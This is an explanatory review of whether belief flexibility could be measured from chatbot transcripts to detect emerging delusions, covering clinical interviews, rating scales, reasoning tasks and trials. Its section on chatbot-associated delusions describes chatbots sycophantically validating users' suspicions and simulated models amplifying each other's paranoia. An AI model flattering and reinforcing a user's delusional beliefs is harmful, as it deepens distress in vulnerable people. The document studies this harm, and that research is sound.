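# Detecting Loss of Belief Flexibility from Chatbot Conversations

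## Belief flexibility and the proposal to monitor it in chats

Belief flexibility is a person's capacity to consider that a strongly held belief might be wrong, revise it in response to new evidence, and think of other explanations. Clinicians assess it by interview, mostly in people with delusions. Reports of people who became delusional during long exchanges with AI chatbots have raised the question of whether software could measure belief flexibility from the chat text and detect a decline.

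In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot about a grey van. In the first week he mentions that it has been parked on his street three evenings in a row, and asks, "Could this be a coincidence?" In the second week he asks for innocent reasons why a van might park there, and argues against each one. By the fourth week the van has gone, and he writes that they must have changed vehicles because he noticed the first one. He adds, "Everything confirms it." A friend who read all four weeks together would probably see the change. The measurement problem is whether a program could detect it reliably without also flagging thousands of people who are only complaining about parking. Whether a company should look for it is a separate question that even an excellent measure would not settle.

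### What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

The DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) start from this wording in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*. A longer DSM definition, reproduced in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, describes a delusion as a false belief that rests on a wrong inference about external reality and persists despite obvious proof to the contrary and the disagreement of almost everyone else. It excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in the copy held by the French health catalogue CISMeF, has the same exclusion but does not require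 a belief to be demonstrably untrue if others do not share it.

*Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* separates falsity, conviction and incorrigibility (resistance to correction), but none of these is a reliable test for delusion by itself. A delusion can be true, as in the paper's example of someone who finds proof of secret surveillance in every trivial event and who, by coincidence, really is under surveillance. *Understanding delusions* points out that a patient may hold a delusion just as other people hold their intensely personal beliefs, so conviction doesn't distinguish the two. Resistance to correction isn't enough either, because people defend overvalued ideas just as stubbornly as delusions. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* instead contrasts them by whether the belief is idiosyncratic, as a delusion is, or shared with a subculture, as an overvalued idea is.

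It helps, then, to describe a belief along several dimensions, which can move separately.

| Dimension | What it describes | The man with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the person believes | Someone is watching his house |
| Conviction | How certain he is, often on a scale from 0 to 100 | Perhaps 40 in the first week, 100 in the fourth |
| Preoccupation | How much time and thought the belief takes up | A passing remark at first, later every night until three |
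| Distress | How much the belief upsets him | He may be terrified, or rather flattered |
| Flexibility | Whether he can consider being mistaken, revise the belief and think of alternatives | He asks about coincidence, then later treats the van's absence as proof |

Belief flexibility is easily confused with conviction. A person can be 95 percent sure of something and still say what would change her mind, while someone who is only fairly sure can have an answer ready for every objection. People can also have delusions and still be flexible. According to *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* (Ward and Garety, 2019), around half of people with delusions are inflexible when an interviewer asks whether they could be mistaken, and the other half concede the possibility.

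### Why flexibility is an attractive target

Before a monitor can look for delusional content, someone has to decide which beliefs are delusional. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of donated conversations, classifies chatbot statements as delusional if they express ideas that are impossible or extremely implausible "relative to shared reality". It exempts commonly held beliefs, even false ones, and gives astrology and common religions as examples. This rule is sensible for a research project, but a company with users in most countries would have to decide what counts as delusional for all of them and defend its decision.

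Assessing belief flexibility seems to avoid the need to rule on whether a belief is true. Ward and Garety describe flexibility as the ability to step back from a belief once formed, consider that it may be wrong, take in new information and generate alternatives. The standard interview items cover the possibility of being mistaken, alternative explanations, and the person's reaction to a hypothetical contradiction. These all concern how someone handles a reason for doubt, whatever the belief is about. There is also a clinical argument for assessing flexibility. Lincoln and colleagues observe that false beliefs are ordinary, and that mentally healthy people commonly hold paranoid ideas and believe in supernatural agents. False beliefs may matter less clinically when the person revises them in response to conflicting evidence.

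Assessing belief flexibility only partly avoids the question of whether the belief is true. To say that the man brushed aside counterevidence, a judge must first decide that the van's departure was counterevidence, and roughly how much it should have shifted a reasonable person in his position. If he really is under surveillance, he is right to dismiss a chatbot's bland reassurance. A physicist who dismisses a chatbot's objection to the conservation of energy is not unwell either. Comparing the user with his own earlier self makes the problem easier because it provides a baseline, but people also grow more certain over a month for good reasons.

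A second difficulty is specific to chats. Flexibility can be observed only when the user encounters evidence or arguments against the belief. If the chatbot agrees with everything, the user may write for weeks without encountering any.

### Delusions that involve chatbots

The term *chatbot-associated delusions* refers to delusional beliefs that arise or grow during heavy chatbot use, whatever the cause. It is more careful than "AI psychosis", the term used in the press. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical themes as conspiracies, the chatbot's supposed awakening to sentience, the divine significance of the conversations, and romance between user and machine. Some of the reported episodes preceded hospitalisation, suicide or violence.

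The best-known explanation is a feedback loop. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) names it after the psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. A user voices a suspicion. The chatbot tends to validate it because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. This tendency is called sycophancy. The reply is fluent and confident, so it reads like an outside opinion. The user becomes surer, and his new messages join the conversation history that shapes the next reply. Isolation strengthens the loop by removing other people who might have disagreed.

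Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. Another played the chatbot and was told to adopt one of six manners, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated every utterance for paranoia from 1 to 10. The chatbot's rating at one step predicted the user's at the next (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's predicted the chatbot's (0.45). This shows that two language models can make each other's messages more paranoid. It is weak evidence about people, since no person took part, and the same article calls many aspects of its proposal speculative. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, they report that a statistical model with influence in both directions fitted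 the donated logs of nineteen people better than one without influence from chatbot to human, though they stress that such a pattern over time cannot establish cause.

Other psychiatrists doubt that chatbots cause much of this. Karthik Sarma, interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it, and heavy chatbot use might be the same kind of sign. It might also worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or bring it forward. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability, but doesn't rule it out. Sarma also co-wrote *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed case reports, which describes a case where the causes are hard to separate. The patient, a 26-year-old medical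 professional, had no history of psychosis, but she had a family history of mental health problems and a prescription for stimulants. She had also been awake for 36 hours, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*.

Hospital records give a broader view. In a Danish study announced in Aarhus University's *New research*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and their misspellings. They found these terms in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most often delusions (11 patients). Another 32 appeared to use chatbots constructively. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate rates of chatbot use or harm.

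The larger study, which Bergson and colleagues published in October 2026, comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives the main figures. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers classified 28 (0.013 percent) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. For 17 of them (61 percent), it was a first episode. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64 percent of these cases and was rarely the catalyst of new ones. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes the scheme behind these categories, which the psychiatrist John Torous helped devise. In this scheme, AI may be the catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of a delusion.

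Twenty-eight is almost certainly an undercount, because it includes only patients whose clinicians mentioned the chatbot in their notes. The amplifier ratings are also uncertain. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the study's preprint, explains that three raters assigned them from the notes using a scheme that nobody has clinically validated. Two of the findings still matter for monitoring. People in a first episode often have no psychiatric diagnosis on file, so a safeguard that relied on known history would miss many of them, which is a fair argument for looking at the conversations themselves. The researchers also found another 28 patients who had delusions *about* AI but no documented use of it, so a delusion's subject is weak evidence of where it came from.

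### Watching the user and testing the chatbot

Much of the research on this problem measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, gave each to a current model, and scored the model's next reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. Because the user's words are fixed in advance, the scores measure only the model. They can help a developer decide what to release, but they cannot show that a particular customer has stopped considering alternatives. A user may grow more rigid even while talking to a model that responds faultlessly.

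A monitor of the user reads the user's side of the transcript. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model whether the user appears to hold delusional or distorted beliefs. The permitted answers are "none", "emotional-dependence", "sentient-ai" and "spiritual-messianic". These labels describe the content of beliefs, and no label fits the man with the van. They also don't distinguish a user who can still doubt such a belief from one who can't.

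The proposals closest to a flexibility monitor come from two clinical papers. Dohnány and colleagues argue that existing filters catch overt dangers such as suicidality but miss "subtle belief amplification", and they suggest privacy-preserving classifiers to detect signs of belief reinforcement. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) proposes that researchers follow a whole dialogue turn by turn, recording how certainty shifts and what happens when someone raises a contradiction. Both proposals need a conversation-level monitor, which scores an entire conversation or a series of them, because each message may seem harmless on its own.

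### How to judge a monitor

Medical screening has terms for this, which a smoke alarm can illustrate. Suppose the kitchens in a block of flats have 10 fires and 1,000 evenings of ordinary cooking over some years. The alarms go off during 9 of the fires and on 50 of the ordinary evenings.

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the alarm catches: 9 out of 10, or 90 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off: 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. Specificity is the remainder, 95 percent.
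- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real: 9 out of 59, or about 15 percent.

In this example, cooking sets off most of the alarms, although people who hear "90 percent sensitive, 95 percent specific" tend to expect that an alarm usually means a fire. The rarer fires are, the larger the share of false alarms. With 10,000 ordinary evenings and the same 10 fires, equally good alarms would go off 509 times, and fewer than 2 percent of those would be for real fires.

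Psychiatric prediction has the same problem. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* describes a Danish system that used more than a thousand variables from patients' health records to predict schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. About 13 of every 100 patients it marked as high-risk later received one of the diagnoses. The automated labeller that Mehta and colleagues used on chat messages did better, with a positive predictive value of 67 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent for users' delusional statements, judged against the majority view of three human raters. But those messages came from people recruited because of such episodes, and about 15 percent of their messages were labelled delusional. In ordinary chats, where such statements are presumably much rarer, a larger share of the labeller's flags would be wrong.

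Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after, and counting hits and misses against a convenient standard cannot establish it. A "flexibility score" computed from chats might also respond to a blunt writing style, anger at the chatbot or tiredness. Morrin regards this as a limit of transcripts themselves, because two people can produce similar language while one is rigid and the other flexible, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin therefore proposes asking people directly, after a short conversation, how certain they are and whether they would consider evidence against what they believe.

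## Clinical interviews and rating scales

Clinicians can already ask people with delusions questions much like Morrin's, using the Maudsley Assessment of Delusions Schedule, an interview first published in 1993. According to *Metacognitive training for delusions (MCTd)* (So, Chan and colleagues, 2015), the interview covers eight dimensions of a delusion, and the questions about flexibility come from the part on how the person maintains the belief. Researchers have asked these questions of people with delusions, people with depression and healthy people, and have repeated them before and after treatment. Any score computed from chats would have to hold up when compared with these results.

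### The Maudsley interview

The interviewer first settles on a single belief, since many patients have several. In *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions* (2011), a pilot study of 13 people, Waller, Freeman and colleagues asked each person which delusion they held most strongly and rated only that one at every later meeting. The interviewer then goes through the person's evidence for the belief. This has to come early because later questions refer back to it.

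The interviewer next asks whether the person could be mistaken. *Thinking Well* (Waller, Emsley and colleagues, 2015) gives the core of the question as "is it at all possible that you are mistaken about this?" Any yes, however grudging, counts as flexible. Some researchers also ask the person to rate the possibility from 0 (no possibility) to 100.

To assess the reaction to hypothetical contradiction, the interviewer invents evidence that would weigh heavily against the belief if it were real, and asks how the person would respond. The man with the van might hear, "Suppose your neighbour showed you a bill from a plumber who parked there on all three evenings." In *Reducing Delusional Conviction through a Cognitive-Based Group Training Game*, Khazaal, Chatton and colleagues (2015) sorted the answers of 172 outpatients with psychotic disorders into four categories. The percentages below combine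 the trial's two groups before treatment, and the man's answers are invented.

| Category | What the man might answer | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the belief | "Then I was wrong about the van." | 19% |
| Changes conviction | "I'd be less sure, I suppose." | 15% |
| Accommodates the evidence | "So they're paying a plumber to watch me." | 30% |
| Ignores or rejects it | "A bill wouldn't prove anything." | 36% |

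About a third of these patients were flexible, counting both those who dismissed the belief and those whose conviction changed. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions* (Garety, Waller and colleagues, 2014) classes an answer as flexible if the person says the new evidence would alter their level of belief in any way. Accommodation fails this test because the belief stays as strong as before. In a transcript, though, it could easily be mistaken for flexibility, because a man who decides that the plumber must be in on it has taken in the new fact, thought about it and given a detailed reply.

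Finally, the interviewer asks for alternative explanations. The wording in Garety and colleagues' trial is "Can you think of any other explanations for the experiences that you have described?", and the interviewer makes clear that unlikely explanations are welcome. One alternative is enough for a flexible score, though some researchers count how many the person gives.

Khazaal and colleagues also asked what would have to happen to make the person think the belief might be wrong, a question that would suit a chat. Before treatment, 56 percent could not describe any such evidence, and another 11 percent described something logically impossible.

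Trained raters mostly agree on the scoring. In *Data-Gathering, Belief Flexibility, and Reasoning Across the Psychosis Continuum*, Ward, Peters and colleagues (2017) measured rater agreement on 45 interviews. Kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.77 for the possibility of being mistaken and 0.86 for alternative explanations.

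Garety and colleagues cite an analysis of 300 people with psychosis in which all three items formed a single factor, meaning that people who were flexible on one tended to be flexible on the others. Ward and Garety still suspect that the items draw on different abilities. To concede a possible mistake, a person has to step back from the belief. To offer an alternative, they also have to come up with another explanation and keep both in mind.

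### Other rating scales

Four other instruments are common in this research, and they differ in how much they reveal about flexibility.

| Instrument | Who rates | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maudsley flexibility items | Interviewer | Now | Possibility of being mistaken, reaction to contradiction, alternative explanations |
| Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (delusions part) | Interviewer | Past week | Preoccupation, conviction, distress and disruption of daily life |
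| Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale | Interviewer | Past week | Conviction, perception of others' views, explanation of why they differ, fixity of ideas, attempts to disprove the belief, insight |
| Peters Delusions Inventory | The person | No set period | Conviction, preoccupation and distress for each of 21 beliefs |
| Beck Cognitive Insight Scale | The person | No set period | Self-reflectiveness and self-certainty |

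The delusions subscale of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales has six items, each scored from 0 to 4, and none concerns belief flexibility. *Effect of applying nursing-based cognitive defusion techniques*, a trial in people with schizophrenia, used this subscale as a questionnaire. The reliability figures it cites are good, with near-perfect agreement between raters (0.99 to 1) and a correlation of 0.70 between repeated tests.

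The Brown scale comes closer, because its interviewer rates both how fixed the idea is and whether the person tries to disprove it. Attempts to disprove an idea might appear in a chat without anyone asking, as when the man requests innocent explanations for the van. The scale's six items give a total from 0 to 24. *Distinguishing delusional beliefs from overvalued ideas in Anorexia Nervosa*, a pilot study, classifies scores up to 12 as good or fair insight, 13 to 17 as an overvalued idea and 18 or more as delusional. A second rater who scored a fifth of the interviews agreed perfectly with the first, but the items were only moderately consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.67). Since the total combines conviction and flexibility, a four-point rise could come from a change in either.

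The Peters and Beck scales are questionnaires, so they would be easy to give to chatbot users. The Peters inventory has no flexibility item, but the Beck scale covers willingness to admit fallibility and consider other explanations. Researchers subtract its self-certainty score from its self-reflectiveness score for an overall index. However, the Beck scale concerns a person's thinking in general rather than one particular belief, and it relies on people noticing their own rigidity. Ward and Garety leave such questionnaires out of their review because many of the processes involved run at least partly outside awareness.

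### Inflexibility, conviction and the circularity objection

Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) graded the quality of the evidence behind 128 results from 16 meta-analyses in their umbrella review (a systematic review of meta-analyses), *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*. Belief inflexibility had a medium-to-large association with conviction in patients with delusions, and a medium association with the overall severity of delusions in patients with psychotic disorders more broadly. The evidence for both was of moderate to high quality. The associations with preoccupation and distress were small.

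In people without a psychotic disorder, who make up most chatbot users, inflexibility had only a small association with psychotic-like experiences, and the evidence was poor. The results from patients were stronger, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the non-clinical studies used a self-report questionnaire and the patient studies used the Maudsley items or a standard reasoning task. The weaker association might be due to the questionnaire. Either way, the patient results can't be assumed to apply to the general public.

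The link with conviction may also arise partly because the questions overlap. If someone says she is 100 percent sure that her neighbours are poisoning her, and a minute later says she could not possibly be mistaken, she has arguably given the same answer twice. The two answers would then correlate even if flexibility were not separate from conviction. The overlap is greatest when researchers ask people to rate the possibility of being mistaken from 0 to 100, which is close to the conviction scale reversed. Samson and colleagues raise this problem, warning that the Maudsley items overlap with measures of symptoms and may have inflated the effects.

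One way to test the objection is to measure flexibility on material unrelated to the delusion. In the evidence-integration task, people rate explanations of an everyday scene as new facts arrive. Samson and colleagues report a small-to-medium association between performance on this task and delusional conviction, and a large one for the Maudsley items, but they consider the evidence for both too weak for a firm conclusion. If the figures are roughly right, some of the link between the Maudsley items and conviction is genuine, but a good part of it may come from asking overlapping questions about the same belief.

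Other results suggest that conviction and flexibility are at least partly separate:

- Garety and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of 110 people who were 100 percent convinced of their delusion also said that they might be mistaken. Taken literally the two answers conflict, so some of this may be careless answering, but a quarter is a lot of people.
- In the same authors' own trial, described below, training changed answers about being mistaken while conviction did not change significantly.
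- Patients with delusions and patients with depression can be equally convinced of an upsetting belief and still react differently to evidence against it.

The last of these comes from a study in Hong Kong, which also shows that the Maudsley questions are not equally informative.

### Admitting doubt and reacting to evidence

Zhu, Kwok and colleagues (2021), in *Inflexibility in Reasoning*, put the Maudsley questions to 56 outpatients with delusions, 57 with depression and 30 healthy people. The depressed and healthy participants had no delusion to discuss, so each chose an upsetting experience from the past two weeks and explained it. One healthy participant believed a renovation worker had been irresponsible, and a depressed participant took her parents' silence as a sign that she was a disappointment to them. The interviewers used only beliefs held with more than 50 percent conviction.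 Average conviction on a scale from 0 to 4 was almost the same in the delusion group (3.32) and the depression group (3.30), and a little lower in the healthy group (3.00).

The percentages below, worked out from the study's counts, are the share of each group who gave an inflexible answer.

| Question | Delusions | Depression | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of being mistaken | 57% | 51% | 31% |
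| Reaction to hypothetical contradiction | 82% | 59% | 38% |
| Alternative explanations | 64% | 48% | 31% |

Reaction to contradiction separated the groups best. The odds of an inflexible answer were 7.53 times as high in the delusion group as in the healthy group, and 3.21 times as high as in the depression group. Answers about the possibility of being mistaken did not differ to a statistically significant degree among the three groups (p = 0.070). With only 30 healthy participants, this result doesn't prove the question useless, and the gap between 57 and 31 percent may well be real. The delusion and depression groups, however, hardly differed on this question.

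This is a problem for a monitor that relies on hedging language. Phrases such as "maybe" and "I could be wrong" are everyday ways of conceding a possible mistake, so a program that counted them would measure something close to what the weakest of the three questions measures. It would tend to miss the 43 percent of deluded patients who readily concede that they might be wrong, and to flag healthy people who are blunt. A user's reaction to contradiction is much harder to score than hedging, because it appears only when the user meets evidence against the belief.

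Even this better question would produce too many false positives to use on its own, apparently because people without delusions can also be stubborn about something that upset them last week. A monitor that flagged every inflexible answer would catch 82 percent of the delusion group, but it would also flag 38 percent of the healthy participants and 59 percent of the depressed ones.

Ward and colleagues asked people whether it was "at all possible" that they were mistaken in believing the sun will rise tomorrow, and between 44 and 51 percent of each group said it was not. Some people presumably interpret "at all possible" as a philosopher would, while others treat it as a practical question. Whether someone concedes doubt therefore depends partly on the belief and partly on how they interpret the question.

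The same study compared 74 patients, 92 people who had lasting psychotic experiences (such as hearing voices) but did not need care, and a control group without such experiences. When asked about their own explanations of these experiences, 56 percent of the patients and 52 percent of those who did not need care conceded that they might be mistaken. Of the 40 controls who answered about an important belief of their own, 70 percent conceded this. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on alternative explanations.

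Ward and colleagues then transcribed 104 of the interviews and rated the full answers, not just the yes or no, for rational reasoning, roughly a deliberate weighing of the explanation. They found clear examples in 36 percent of the patients, 81 percent of the people who needed no care and 79 percent of the controls. This is the most encouraging result here for text-based detection, because the full answers distinguished groups that the yes or no did not. However, the raters could see what each person believed, which may have biased their ratings. A second rater, who worked blind on 21 of the transcripts, reached a kappa of 0.67. The transcripts were also richer than most chats because an interviewer had asked every participant to explain and reconsider a belief.

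Scores on these questions may also reflect general mental ability. In Zhu and colleagues' whole sample, people who were slower at switching between numbers and letters in a paper-and-pencil test were less likely to give an alternative explanation (a correlation of −0.30). But the groups still differed in flexibility after Zhu and colleagues controlled for estimated IQ, so ability alone does not explain the differences.

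### Whether the scores track change

A measure used to detect loss of belief flexibility must register real changes in a person's flexibility without fluctuating otherwise. The best evidence on both properties comes from trials of therapies that teach people with delusions to reason more carefully.

Group scores change little over short periods without training. In a Hong Kong study by So and colleagues, some patients spent four weeks on a waiting list. Among them, the share who conceded they might be mistaken rose from 57 to 59 percent, and the share who reacted flexibly to a contradiction fell from 14 to 12 percent. In the 2011 pilot by Waller and colleagues, ratings of the possibility of being mistaken did not change significantly over two weeks.

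Results over longer periods are less reassuring. Khazaal and colleagues followed patients receiving only usual care for about nine months. The share who reacted flexibly to a hypothetical contradiction rose from 41 to 62 percent, while the share who conceded that they might be mistaken fell slightly, from 57 to 51 percent, although both measures are supposed to capture the same capacity. Part of the change may be an artefact, because many patients dropped out and the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. People may also learn what a good answer to the hypothetical sounds like. The same patients' average Beck scores barely changed.

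The trials also tested whether training changes the scores. Garety and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people with delusions to the Maudsley Review Training Programme or to computer tasks unrelated to reasoning. The programme takes one and a half to three hours. Participants guess at partly hidden pictures, watch film clips that invite hasty conclusions, and practise thinking of less threatening explanations. They then do homework over the next two weeks. A trial by So and colleagues used four weekly one-to-one sessions on similar themes. The table gives the share of flexible answers before and after the training or comparison period.

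| Trial and question | With training | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Garety: possibility of being mistaken | 48% → 69% | 38% → 43% |
| Garety: reaction to contradiction | 31% → 38% | 26% → 36% |
| Garety: alternative explanations | 22% → 44% | 21% → 27% |
| So: possibility of being mistaken | 59% → 100% | 57% → 59% |
| So: reaction to contradiction | 14% → 71% | 14% → 12% |

The scores can therefore change within weeks, but which scores changed differed between the trials. In London, training changed scores for the possibility of being mistaken and probably for alternative explanations (p = 0.051), but had no detectable effect on reaction to contradiction. In Hong Kong, the change in reaction to contradiction was clearly greater than on the waiting list, while the difference for the possibility of being mistaken just missed significance (p = 0.062).

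The trials differ in the same way over which item was linked to improvement. In the trial by So and colleagues, patients whose reaction to contradiction improved also had larger reductions in their delusions, whereas a change in conceding a mistake did not predict such reductions. In the trial by Garety and colleagues, conceding a mistake was the item that seemed to account for part of the effect on paranoia (about 39 percent), though this result too fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

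Neither trial is strong enough to settle the question. In the London trial, the assessors knew which patients had received the training. The Hong Kong trial used blinded assessors, but only 26 of its 44 patients had scores at every stage after treatment began. The Hong Kong result is also partly circular, because reacting flexibly to contradiction is defined as being willing to lower one's conviction, and conviction was one of the outcomes. Patients who spend hours learning that hasty conclusions can be wrong may learn to say so in an interview without thinking differently at home.

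Later versions of the London training give some idea of how long gains last. Thinking Well added four therapy sessions to the computer programme. In a trial with 31 people, Waller and colleagues found moderate to large effects on flexibility and on paranoid conviction, though these were generally smaller two weeks after therapy than just after it. Assessors again knew who had received the therapy. *How Inclusive, User-Centered Design Research Can Improve Psychological Therapies for Psychosis* (Hardy, Wojdecka and colleagues, 2018) reports on a longer version tried with 14 people, 12 of whom finished. Flexibility improved only slightly, but the gains lasted through four weeks of follow-up. The effects on paranoia and well-being were larger. Hardy and colleagues then redesigned the therapy as SlowMo, which combines eight face-to-face sessions with a phone app for use in daily life.

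All these trials measured improvement in groups of people who already had delusions, which is their main limitation for a monitor. Individuals' answers can change in opposite directions while the group average stays steady. A monitor would need to know how much one person's answers vary from week to week when nothing is wrong, and the trials do not report this for the Maudsley questions. Yes-or-no scoring makes the problem worse, because a person can lose much of their flexibility before a yes becomes a no. The 0-to-100 version is finer, but in Garety and colleagues' trial the trained and untrained groups differed by only about 10 points, while people's scores typically lay more than 20 points from the average.

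Detecting a decline also requires patients who still have flexibility to lose. Only about one in seven of the Hong Kong patients reacted flexibly to contradiction before training. The man with the van would have been a better subject in his first week, when he could still suggest coincidence as an explanation, but he had no reason to see a clinician then.

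## Experiments and formal models of belief revision

The Maudsley interview does not establish how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. If a neighbour produced a plumber's bill, the man with the van should become less suspicious, but nobody can calculate by how much. In laboratory tasks, researchers control the evidence, and in the simplest tasks they can use basic arithmetic to calculate how sure a person should be.

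### Jumping to conclusions

The beads task uses two jars. One holds 85 black beads and 15 white ones, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter secretly picks a jar and shows the participant beads from it one at a time. After each bead, the participant can say which jar it came from or ask for another bead. Researchers usually count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions.

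The jars are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. A black bead is about 5.67 times (85/15) as likely to come from the mostly black jar as from the other, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of that jar by 5.67. Two black beads give odds of about 32 to 1, or a probability of 97 percent. If the jars were mixed 60:40 instead, each black bead would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Two would give odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent, and it would take nine in a row to pass 97 percent.

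A person who decides after two black beads will be wrong 3 times in 100 with the first pair of jars and almost one time in three with the second. Deciding early is not irrational in itself. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* (Pytlik, Soll and colleagues, 2020) adds that the task doesn't define a correct number of beads to ask for.

Freeman and Garety (2014), in *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, counted jumping to conclusions among the most replicated findings about people with delusions, and thought it led them to accept delusional ideas too quickly. Pytlik and colleagues later tested 300 patients with psychotic disorders and 51 healthy people on a version of the task in which a fisherman catches fish from one of two ponds and participants decide which pond it is. One pond has 80 percent orange fish and 20 percent blue,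 and the other has the reverse, so after two orange fish there is a 94 percent probability that the pond is the mostly orange one. In the study, 53 percent of patients and 41 percent of healthy people decided after one or two fish, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Among the patients, the number of fish they asked for had almost no correlation with delusional conviction (−0.10, also not significant).

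The patients jumped to conclusions about as often as patients in other studies, where roughly half do, but the healthy people did so at three to four times the usual rate for the beads task. The procedure may explain this. Participants kept seeing fish after they had decided, which perhaps made an early answer feel less final, and they also had to estimate probabilities as they went. Two other studies with this version found rates of 42 and 44 percent in healthy people. The result shows that fairly small changes to a task can make healthy people look hasty. It therefore doesn't prove that patients and healthy people are alike, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.91 to 3.02) is compatible with a real difference.

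Samson and colleagues graded the meta-analyses and found moderate-quality evidence of medium to large differences between people with psychosis and comparison groups on such tasks. A group difference probably exists, but it may have little to do with delusions specifically. In *Data Gathering Bias*, people who jumped to conclusions had an average IQ of 94.8, against 106.2 for the others. According to a summary by Pytlik and colleagues, *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability* (Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues, 2021) found that IQ accounted for much of the link between jumping to conclusions and psychotic symptoms. Some people may also misunderstand the instructions.

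It isn't clear that intelligence fully explains the tendency to jump to conclusions. In *Data Gathering Bias*, the tendency was associated with IQ, but patients in a first episode of psychosis still differed from healthy people. Pytlik and colleagues found no significant link between their measure of verbal IQ and hasty decisions. Rauschenberg, Reininghaus and colleagues (2021), in *The jumping to conclusions reasoning bias as a cognitive factor*, hold that the bias contributes to the progression and persistence of psychosis. The dispute is still open, so a measure of hasty conclusions might partly measure general ability.

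Haste would be even harder to score in a chat, because a program would have to assume the starting odds and the strength of the evidence, which are both known in the beads task. Suppose the odds that someone was watching the man's house were 1 to 100,000 before he saw the van, and that the van is 32 times as likely to park there on three evenings if someone is watching. This evidence is as strong as two black beads, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 3,000. The man would be wrong to feel sure, although a participant in the beads task, who starts at even odds, would be right to feel sure with the same evidence.

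### Bias against disconfirmatory evidence

A hasty conclusion does less harm if the person later gives it up. Bias against disconfirmatory evidence is a tendency to keep an interpretation when later information counts against it. Researchers usually measure this bias with the evidence-integration task.

In an invented example, the participant reads, "Anna is standing in her kitchen with tears running down her face," and rates four explanations from 0 to 100. Two of them, that she has had bad news and that she has quarrelled with her husband, are lures that seem likely at first. A third, that she is practising to become a fountain, is absurd. The true explanation, that she is chopping onions, initially seems possible but not likely. The participant then learns, one at a time, that Anna is humming and that there is a knife in her hand, and can change the ratings after each fact. The score is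 how far the ratings of the lures fall from first to last.

Zhu and colleagues gave this task to the people they had interviewed with the Maudsley questions. Patients with delusions lowered their ratings of the lures by 23 points on average, healthy people by 22 and depressed patients by 16. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.255). Yet in the interview, the patients with delusions had reacted far less flexibly than the other groups to evidence against their own beliefs.

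One plausible reading is that people with delusions can revise their view of Anna's kitchen normally and have trouble only with the belief that matters to them, but this is not established. Individual scores varied widely, and 11 of the 56 patients with delusions had no score on the task. Zhu and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which the task did separate patients with strong delusions from other groups. Samson and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence for the bias at all.

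If this interpretation is right, a monitor couldn't use a person's general behaviour in chats to judge how flexible they are about a particular belief. A user may accept corrections to his spreadsheet but reject every innocent explanation for a van he finds suspicious, and only his replies about the van would be informative.

### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

Researchers have also used chatbot conversations to test how people respond to real arguments against one of their own beliefs. They chose conspiracy theories, which are often unusual and strongly held. Most are not clinical delusions, since other people share them.

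In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which they asked American adults online to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why they believed it. A language model condensed each answer into a single statement, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued against it (GPT-4 in the first experiment, GPT-5.2 in the second) and rated the same statement again. The analysis covers 2,193 people whose first rating was at least 50. The average first rating was above 80 in both experiments.

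To find out what made the conversations work, Costello and colleagues varied them in several ways.

| Experiment | What happened | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation with evidence | 10.9 |
| 1 | Chatbot told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
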